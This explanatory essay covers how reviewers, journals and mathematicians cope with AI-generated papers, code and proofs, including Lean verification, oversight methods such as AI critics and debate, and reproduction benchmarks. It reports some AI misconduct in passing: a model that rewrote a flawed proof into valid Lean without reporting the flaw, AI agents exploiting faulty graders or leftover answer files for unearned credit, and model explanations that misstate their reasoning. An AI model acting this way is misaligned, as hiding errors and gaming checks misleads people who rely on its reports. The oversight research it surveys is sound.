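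A limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, more than most researchers would want to submit. The rule stops the most extreme cases, but the total can keep growing if more people use their allowance or if co-authors take turns submitting. Naito would instead cap the total work an institution accepts for review, estimating each submission's share from easily counted features such as pages and references. Authors who exceed the cap would have to wait. The system needs no reviewers because nobody judges the content at this stage, but it would delay an excellent long paper just as it would a worthless one. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, this approach typically gives institutions three more years than adding reviewers alone.

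In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that safeguards often move the burden to someone else. For example, if a journal uses software to detect AI-written papers, someone has to deal with the authors whose papers it wrongly flags.

Open-source software projects, like journals, accept work from strangers, and some have reported a rise in poor AI-written submissions that take up their main developers' time, according to Scientific American. A company has more control because it could ask its engineers to submit less code, but it often has an incentive to want more. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about being expected to merge three pull requests a week.

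#### Authors who answer for their work

Respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues most often chose self-review as one of the two most helpful measures. In self-review, developers check their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to. Explaining the purpose of the change to the reviewer came a close second. These are developers' opinions, and nobody measured the effect on the code.

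There is a good economic reason to expect self-review to work. Suppose AI writes a change in 10 minutes and a person needs an hour to understand it. An author who passes the changes straight on can submit 48 in an eight-hour day, creating 48 hours of work for other people, but one who has to understand each change first can submit only six. Requiring self-review therefore limits submissions without a quota, and makes the person who decides how much to submit spend the time needed to understand it.

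AI can help authors find mistakes in their own papers before submission, which leaves fewer for reviewers to find. Two 2026 conferences, STOC and ICML, offered authors AI feedback on their papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

It is hard to enforce a requirement that authors understand the code they submit. A reviewer can ask an author to explain a change, but the author can get the explanation from the same AI that wrote it. One engineering manager asks the team to run an AI review before submitting anything, then runs it again to check whether they did. The manager can then tell whether the author ran the review, but not whether the author understood the code.

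*Managing Verification Debt* suggests naming a person who must check each critical claim in a research project before the next stage relies on it. This makes clear who should have done the checking, provided that person has the time and knowledge to do it. Otherwise they may become what Naito, using researcher Madeleine Elish's term, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. An engineer who has to sign off on 48 changes a day is in roughly that position.

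## Machine-checked mathematics that people cannot read

Mathematicians can use proof checkers to make up for the shortage of reviewers, an option most engineers and journal editors lack. A checker can confirm a proof far too long for anyone to read. One took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 23 years of full-time work just to look at it all. But people still have to make sure the formal statement is the right one, and a paper published alongside a checked proof can contain a different argument with its own mistakes.

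### Proofs that defeated human referees

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The text reduced the infinitely many possible packings to a few thousand arrangements, and the computer ruled these out by solving around 100,000 optimisation problems.

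The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the written part in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof so that a proof checker could verify it. He and his colleagues finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the proof.

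A referee could have repeated any one of the calculations, but there were far too many to repeat them all. Superhuman general AI can also produce more work than its reviewers can check, even if they could check any single part of it.

Other proofs have too few possible referees. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, asked specialists in formalisation to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, confirming the proof took half a year. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told the magazine that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when all the concepts it uses are already in the computer. Because formalising took so long, few mathematicians had their work checked this way before AI could do it.

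### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both written as computer code. This one states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines formally state that if m and n are even natural numbers, then m + n is even. The other three lines are the proof. Since m and n are even, m equals a + a for some number a, and n equals b + b for some number b. The sum is therefore twice (a + b). The word "omega" calls a program that handles routine arithmetic like this.

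Lean expands these short instructions into a much longer proof in which every step applies one of a few logical rules. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks each step. The arithmetic program may have bugs, but if it produces a faulty step, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel checks proofs written by an AI in the same way, so the AI can guess, make mistakes or even try to deceive. Nobody has to trust it, just as nobody had to trust the man who posted the factors of RSA-260.

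People have to trust Lean's kernel. It has only several thousand lines of code, so experts can inspect it closely, but Lean has had bugs like any other software. According to the Hindustan Times, programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

Separate versions of a checker don't help if the logic they all implement has a flaw. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, address this with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound (IT之家, *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？*, 2026). Somebody has to check that proof too, so a little circularity remains, but far less than when one person checks another's reasoning.

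Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran several of these programs on the Riemann proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

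Lean files can also run code while the computer processes them, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the check. To guard against this, the reviewers exported the proof as a plain record of its steps, with no code to run, and gave that record to the checkers.

### What people still have to check

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether any odd number above 1 is perfect is a very old problem. Suppose someone wants to prove that none is, but writes a formal definition of "perfect" that mistakenly counts the number itself among its divisors. The divisors of 6 then add up to 12, and no number above 1 equals the sum of its divisors. The theorem becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines, which is valid but doesn't address the old problem.

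Lean's conventions can cause similar mistakes. Subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by 0 also gives 0. An author who forgets this can state a theorem that differs from the intended one in just a few cases, possibly the ones that made the problem hard.

The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement. The zeta function, which maps complex numbers to complex numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. The difficulty is in defining the zeta function, because the statement is meaningless if the definition is wrong. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people added the theory of this function and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library. They did so before anyone had proved the hypothesis, so nobody could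 have adjusted the statement to fit a particular proof.

Authors can also add axioms. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three that Lean users accept as standard.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

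- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had processed the whole library without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the library was exactly Mathlib's statement, which reviewers had copied into a separate file for comparison.
- Several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

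With the separate file, a person only has to read a few lines. A contributor to the Zulip chat where Lean's users discuss their work recommends such files because they give everyone a clear target. Sutherland also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This tests a definition well, because a faulty one would probably make some of those proofs fail.

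The amount of human checking therefore depends on how many theorems there are and how unfamiliar their definitions are, and hardly at all on the length of the proofs. For a release of ten formalised results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Results in an obscure field can still be hard to check, because the definitions may be new to Mathlib and only a handful of people may know what they should be.

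### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. According to noze, the model found arrangements with n<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the count grows substantially faster than Erdős expected.

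Much larger results followed in the autumn:

| | Navier–Stokes | October release | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 September | 6 October | 20 November |
| Written argument | 166 pages | 722 manuscripts | a four-page note without the proof |
| Work involved | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result | one mathematician and Claude for about six weeks |
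| Checked in Lean | yes | about 42% of main results | yes |

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and stretches. The vortex's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, listed four statements, any of which would settle it. The proof establishes one that allows an outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

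OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the problem, or nearly 800 million for every page of the paper. GPT-6 Astra then produced the Lean version in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would need:

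166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours

That is about 64 years of full-time work for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even at the textbook rate, it would take more than three years. Formalisation used to take so much work that mathematicians reserved it for special cases such as Kepler's conjecture, but this time it took less time than finding the proof.

#### The October release

A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average computation was equivalent to three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Most results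 came from a single prompt, which told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

thezvi (2026) reports that the release covered 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important open problems in mathematics. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Another result reduced the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers from about n<sup>2.37</sup> steps to n<sup>2.25</sup>. The weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis was in the release too. Mathematicians already knew of a region without zeros, but it became thinner and thinner further up the complex plane. The new proof gives a strip of constant width.

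Only some of the work in the release had gone through a proof checker. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

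So far, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%, have needed withdrawal or revision. thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so if there were many more, they would have turned up. That is reasonable for the famous problems, but less convincing for an obscure result that only a few people could follow, since those people now have hundreds of other manuscripts to read. Reviewing the 719 remaining manuscripts would take about 28 years of full-time work if a referee needed two working weeks for each. OpenAI plans to formalise more of the results, which will help more than recruiting referees would.

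#### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge began working on the Riemann hypothesis in earnest on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. On 15 November he and Claude successfully combined several existing methods, and by the next day they had also proved a more general version of the hypothesis. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The work produced over 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

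Unlike OpenAI in September, Alpöge published no written version of the proof. This made the proof much harder to learn from, but avoided a problem that three mathematicians had found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

### A checked theorem and a different paper

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code meant to formalise it. The Lean code proves the theorem, but parts of its proof use a different argument from the paper's.

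The AI receives a formal statement and a written proof, and must produce a Lean proof of the statement. It runs each attempt through the checker and revises it until the checker accepts it. The checker tests only the Lean proof, so if the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to find a way around it but doesn't have to report it.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a simple, true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

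#### Four derivatives or five

One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code concerns an equation in which one function, F, is given and another has to be found. The proof relies on the solution varying gently whenever F does. Mathematicians measure this with derivatives. The first derivative is the rate at which a function changes, the second is the rate at which the first changes, and so on. The paper states that to control the solution's derivatives up to order m, it is enough to control those of F up to order m + 4. The Lean code requires control up to order m + 5.

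Both arguments break F down into waves with different frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|. In the paper, controlling four extra derivatives of F shrinks each wave by a factor of (1 + |k|)<sup>4</sup>, so the contribution of each frequency is at most a constant times:

(1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)<sup>−4</sup> = (1 + |k|)<sup>−3</sup>

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so the sum over all of them is finite if the power is greater than 2 in size, and a power of 3 is enough. The Lean code uses a more general lemma that leaves a power of 4, so it needs one more derivative of F.

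According to this argument, the paper's bound is right and the Lean code proves a weaker one. The weaker bound is still enough for the theorem because F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not verified this part of the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

#### A different argument

The other mismatch is harder to assess. To show that two solutions of the fluid equations are the same, the paper limits the size of an integral using only a local measure of the difference between their velocities. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper uses a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a version that is easier to prove, perhaps because the AI would otherwise have had to formalise the harder theorem too.

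Bastounis and colleagues say that finding such mismatches by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra confirmed each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, but only after the researchers told it where to look. They suspect there are more, and expect the same problem in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

#### What the mismatches put in doubt

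The Navier–Stokes theorem is not in doubt, because its formal statement and Lean proof don't depend on the paper. Anyone who only needs to know that the equations can break down, or who wants to use that fact in another proof, can ignore the mismatches.

They do matter to someone who uses the paper for anything else. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound for another problem can't cite the Lean check as evidence for it, and a reader who gets stuck on page 122 can't assume that the passage is correct and that they have misunderstood it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other, even though the proof checker was supposed to replace referees.

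The mismatches also weaken Cook's comparison of 17 hours with 64 years, because translating every lemma faithfully would be more work than finding some Lean proof of the final theorem. But the comparison isn't meaningless, since human formalisers often simplify arguments too.

Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. They reason that mathematical writing can be ambiguous, and that resolving an ambiguity can depend on an unsolved mathematical question. Their result is about the worst possible texts, and a competent specialist could probably resolve most ambiguities in a typical paper.

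An easier improvement would be to link every lemma in a paper to a formal statement, as the release that noze describes does for its main results. Readers could then compare the two statements without following either proof. A table of these links would have shown the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 on the day of publication. It wouldn't show that the paper's proof of the lemma was correct, but readers would at least know which of the paper's claims they could safely use.

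### Proofs without understanding

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the Riemann proof in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The group argues that AI companies are replacing the values of mathematics with their own, ranking technical validity above clarity, accountability and understanding. It says that no human can claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. It also warns that the companies are gaining scientific power, which can lead to other kinds of power, and calls for democratic oversight.

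The point about certainty is the weakest. Human referees don't provide full certainty either. Twelve of them spent four years on a proof of Kepler's conjecture and still could not fully certify it. A proof that several independent proof checkers have accepted is much less likely to be wrong than a typical published one.

The point about understanding is stronger, and Alpöge largely concedes it. He said publicly that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. If a colleague asks why the proof uses a particular construction, nobody may be able to answer. Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so learning that it is true changes less than one might expect. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a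 new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The 17 million lines may well contain such an advance, but mathematicians would still have to find it in the proof.

#### Why the companies publish anyway

OpenAI said it released the Navier–Stokes proof because the world should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from coming models. In October, it said it wanted to advance knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release the results, and it promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding them. The Association for Human Mathematics thinks the companies use such milestones as little more than publicity for the superintelligence they hope to build.

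Both sides can be partly right about the motives. Proving a famous theorem is excellent publicity, and OpenAI's stated reason for the September release concerns AI rather than fluids. But keeping a proof secret until someone in the company understood it would also have drawbacks, because other mathematicians might spend years on a solved problem and the few people at the company would have to do work that thousands outside could share.

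A better compromise might be to publish the proof at once and pay for the work of explaining it, which is roughly what OpenAI has promised. Whether that is enough depends on how much OpenAI spends. Three hours of computation can produce a result that takes a specialist weeks to work through, and universities don't usually give specialists much credit for explaining a theorem that a machine has already proved.

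#### How experts catch up

Mathematicians have already understood some AI proofs. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, which found the proof on the third day. The theorem limits how much less of its input a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that it also has a Lean certificate.

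Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, so she must have followed at least its main idea. Outside researchers have found their own proof of the faster method for multiplying matrices, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Radziwiłł's half-page version of a 49-page argument suggests that some AI proofs are long only because nobody has simplified them.

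In these examples, experts already knew the problem well and the proofs were of manageable length. The Riemann proof will be much harder to understand. Its 175,187 files, at about a hundred lines each, are short enough to read one at a time, but doing so is a poor way to understand the proof as a whole.

Unlike a long written proof, a formal proof lets software trace exactly which earlier results each step depends on, so researchers can find the most important lemmas and remove unused ones. The Navier–Stokes code, for example, proves at least one bound that the final theorem never uses. After each simplification, the checker can confirm that the proof still works. AI can do much of this tidying, though a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer.

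The Clay Mathematics Institute won't award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis immediately. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait gives experts time to find mistakes in a human proof, but with a machine-checked proof they are more likely to spend it looking for the ideas.

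Mathematicians may also get help from a proof written without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. The Lean proof doesn't show whether Masullo's argument is right, because a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion. If his argument is right, mathematicians may learn from it why the hypothesis is true long before anyone makes sense of the Lean proof's 17 million lines.

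## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

AI can already do much of the mechanical work of checking, such as rerunning the code behind a research paper or comparing a report with its author's logs. It is much worse at judging whether a research idea is good. In one test, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In theory, two AIs that argue against each other could let a person judge work that is too long to read, but only if each AI can find the other's mistakes.

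### What a checker has to add

People turn to AI checkers when they run out of human reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 research papers in 228 hours. If each paper needed three reviewers for five hours each, about 28 people would have to review full-time to keep up with FARS alone. Reproducing results can take even longer. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites an effort in which 347 researchers helped reproduce 110 social science papers.

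An AI checker can improve the odds of finding faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written reports have a serious fault. A checker flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 sound reports, so a person has to read 170 reports instead of 1,000. Of the 830 reports that pass, 20 are faulty, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. If the checker had flagged 170 reports at random, only about 17 would have been faulty.

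An equally good second checker would find 16 of the remaining 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first's. A copy of the first checker might miss all 20, because copies share errors. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that when AI evaluates AI, nothing outside the models shows what is true. Using another company's model helps somewhat, though leading models learn from much of the same text. Outside evidence, such as the result of running a program, is better because the checker's training can't change it.

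Even an unreliable checker can help if it gives a person something short to judge. In the commercial dispute, the reviewer could confirm a contradiction by reading the two pages an AI pointed to, without having to trust the AI. Liu and colleagues propose short records that state a claim the AI relies on, the evidence for it, where it applies and who has checked it. For example, a senior engineer could approve a rule about when to favour readable code over fast code, and colleagues could reuse that approval. One careful check can serve many uses this way, but the method helps less with a result that comes up only once. The record may also fail to show how the AI reached its answer. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations often didn't reflect how the models had reached their answers.

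### AI critics

An AI critic reads a piece of work and the original request, then lists suspected faults, with the location and reason for each. A person looks at each place and decides whether the fault is real. If an AI wrote the work, it can fix the confirmed faults and send the new version back to the critic.

Suppose a reviewer would need ten hours to read a report properly. An AI critic lists 20 suspected faults, each takes five minutes to check, and three turn out to be real. The reviewer has found three faults in 1 hour and 40 minutes, but knows little about the rest of the report, where the critic may have missed others. A critic that flags more suspected faults will miss fewer real ones, but the reviewer will waste more time on false alarms.

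In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model based on GPT-4 to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they seem to have helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

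### Breaking the work into parts

Another method is to divide a large result into parts small enough for a person to judge. Suppose an AI delivers a 1,000-page report with one conclusion. The AI breaks the conclusion into ten claims that together imply it, then breaks each claim into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten again. Each of the 1,000 smallest claims is then supported by about one page of the report.

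In 2021 Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to train a model to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had one for the whole book. People could check each summary against the passage or summaries it was based on, without reading the book. The finished summaries were as good as human ones for only about 5% of books, and often read like lists of events. One weakness is that a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and a person judging the summary of chapter 2 alone can't know that.

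The person also has to judge whether each group of ten claims implies the one above it. The report contains 111 such groups, which brings the total to 1,111 judgements. At five minutes each, they take about 93 hours, which is longer than reading the report would take.

Several people could share the work, but they might lose sight of the whole. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which teams tried to write an empirical paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together, and working with AI in private sessions made it harder for members to understand one another's results. Farach and colleagues therefore suggest building AI tools that connect team members' work and show where the members disagree.

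### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs take opposite sides of a question, a person decides who has won, and training rewards the winner. This avoids most of the 1,111 judgements because the second AI chooses what the person looks at.

In the example, the second AI picks whichever of the ten main claims it considers false. The first AI defends that claim with the ten smaller ones beneath it, and the second AI picks again. After three rounds they reach a claim that rests on a single page. The person judges that claim and the three groups of claims on the way to it, which makes four judgements instead of 1,111. As long as the second AI can always find a false claim where there is one, a report will survive every challenge if and only if it is sound.

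An opponent can also test claims that a person can't quickly confirm. A clerk can't easily tell whether a delivery route through forty towns is the shortest. But if a shorter one exists, the opponent can win by presenting it, and the clerk only has to add up the distances. Similarly, if an AI reports that a case file contains no contradictions, its opponent can refute this by pointing to two pages that conflict.

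Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how much debate could help a judge who can make only quick checks. Given the right evidence, such a judge can confirm the "yes" answers to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably many harder problems, such as determining whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

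Debate can help even when the debaters are imperfect. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The questions suited debate unusually well because much of the evidence was in short passages that the debaters could quote, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

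### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate can fail if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose an AI argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge design is safe, and one step is false. Its opponent has simulated the bridge and seen it collapse, so it knows that one of the steps is wrong but can't tell which. If it has to name one, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The person examines the step it names, finds nothing wrong and sides with the AI that called the bridge safe.

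An AI that produces a flawed argument may not know where the flaw is, since producing such an argument can be much easier than finding the flaw. A person judging the argument also can't reject every long argument in which critics fail to find a mistake, because a correct argument of 1,000 steps would look the same.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw:

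1. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the bridge example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%, too low to accept the design. To win, the prover has to show that some estimate is wrong, which works roughly like a bet at the estimator's odds. If it places a bet that pays one dollar when a random step is true, it gains 0.1 cents 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 99.9 cents the other time. It breaks even on average because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

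The same rules can defeat an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are true, an estimate of 99.9% is almost right for each one, so the prover gains almost nothing by disputing any of them. Yet together the estimates imply only a 37% chance that the conclusion follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the individual claims change slightly. An argument that combines many separate signs of metal fatigue might be stable, because its conclusion could still hold without a few of them. Mathematical proofs are not stable in this sense if they are chains of 1,000 steps that must all be true, but proof checkers can usually verify them.

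The theorem also assumes that the estimator has roughly as much computing power as the prover, that training makes both play close to their best, and that the person judges the final claim correctly. If these assumptions hold, the honest side can win without doing vastly more work than its opponent. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and a person asking such a question will rarely know in advance whether it has one.

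### Reproducing research

Tests on real research show more directly what AI checkers can do. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce specified results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and propose further tests of its conclusions. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do the work with little supervision.

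| Team | Reproduced the results |
|---|---|
| People only | 94% |
| People assisted by AI | 91% |
| Led by AI | 37% |

The gap between the first two groups is about one team, if the groups were roughly equal in size. But the teams without AI found significantly more of the major coding errors. People with an assistant may have read the code less carefully themselves, though the result doesn't prove it. The AI-led teams took longer than the others and found fewer errors of every kind.

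These trials took place between February and November 2024, and AI has since become far better at reproducing results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code to run to answer questions. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, GPT-5 scored 84.6%, GPT-5.4 scored up to 97.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with the best software scored 100%. The software mattered a lot, since GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% with another program.

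AI now also saves people time on this work. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working with an AI agent took less than half as long as people without one. A fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the person finished, so the true time saving is probably larger.

The newer results don't overturn the finding about major errors. CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code is known to work, so an agent never has to conclude that a paper is wrong. Getting a program to run is a different skill from noticing that its author merged two datasets incorrectly, and the second is closer to what a reviewer needs.

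If an AI checker's confidence were reliably lower on its wrong verdicts, people could check only the verdicts with low confidence. On CORE-Bench, the agents' confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were also underconfident overall, succeeding 93% of the time but reporting an average confidence of 32%. That wouldn't matter much if they had been less confident about their mistakes.

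Automatic checks can have faults too. In the original 45 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer that an agent could read in a file left over from an earlier run. Most of these faults became apparent only when agents became good enough to reach them. Groups of AI agents have also exploited faulty automatic graders to get credit for work they hadn't done properly.

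### Judging research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, most of which no program can score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one, and the model has to identify the preferred one. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

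Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated how often researchers agree by combining scores from different people. For each proposal, they randomly picked the score of another researcher who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, then checked whether the proposal the first researcher preferred still scored higher. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

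Researchers agreed this often only because of how the test was made. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only strongly held judgements raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it to 77%. The models' low scores therefore come from cases people found relatively clear.

A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. More time seems to help. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved with extra effort in both formats they tried.

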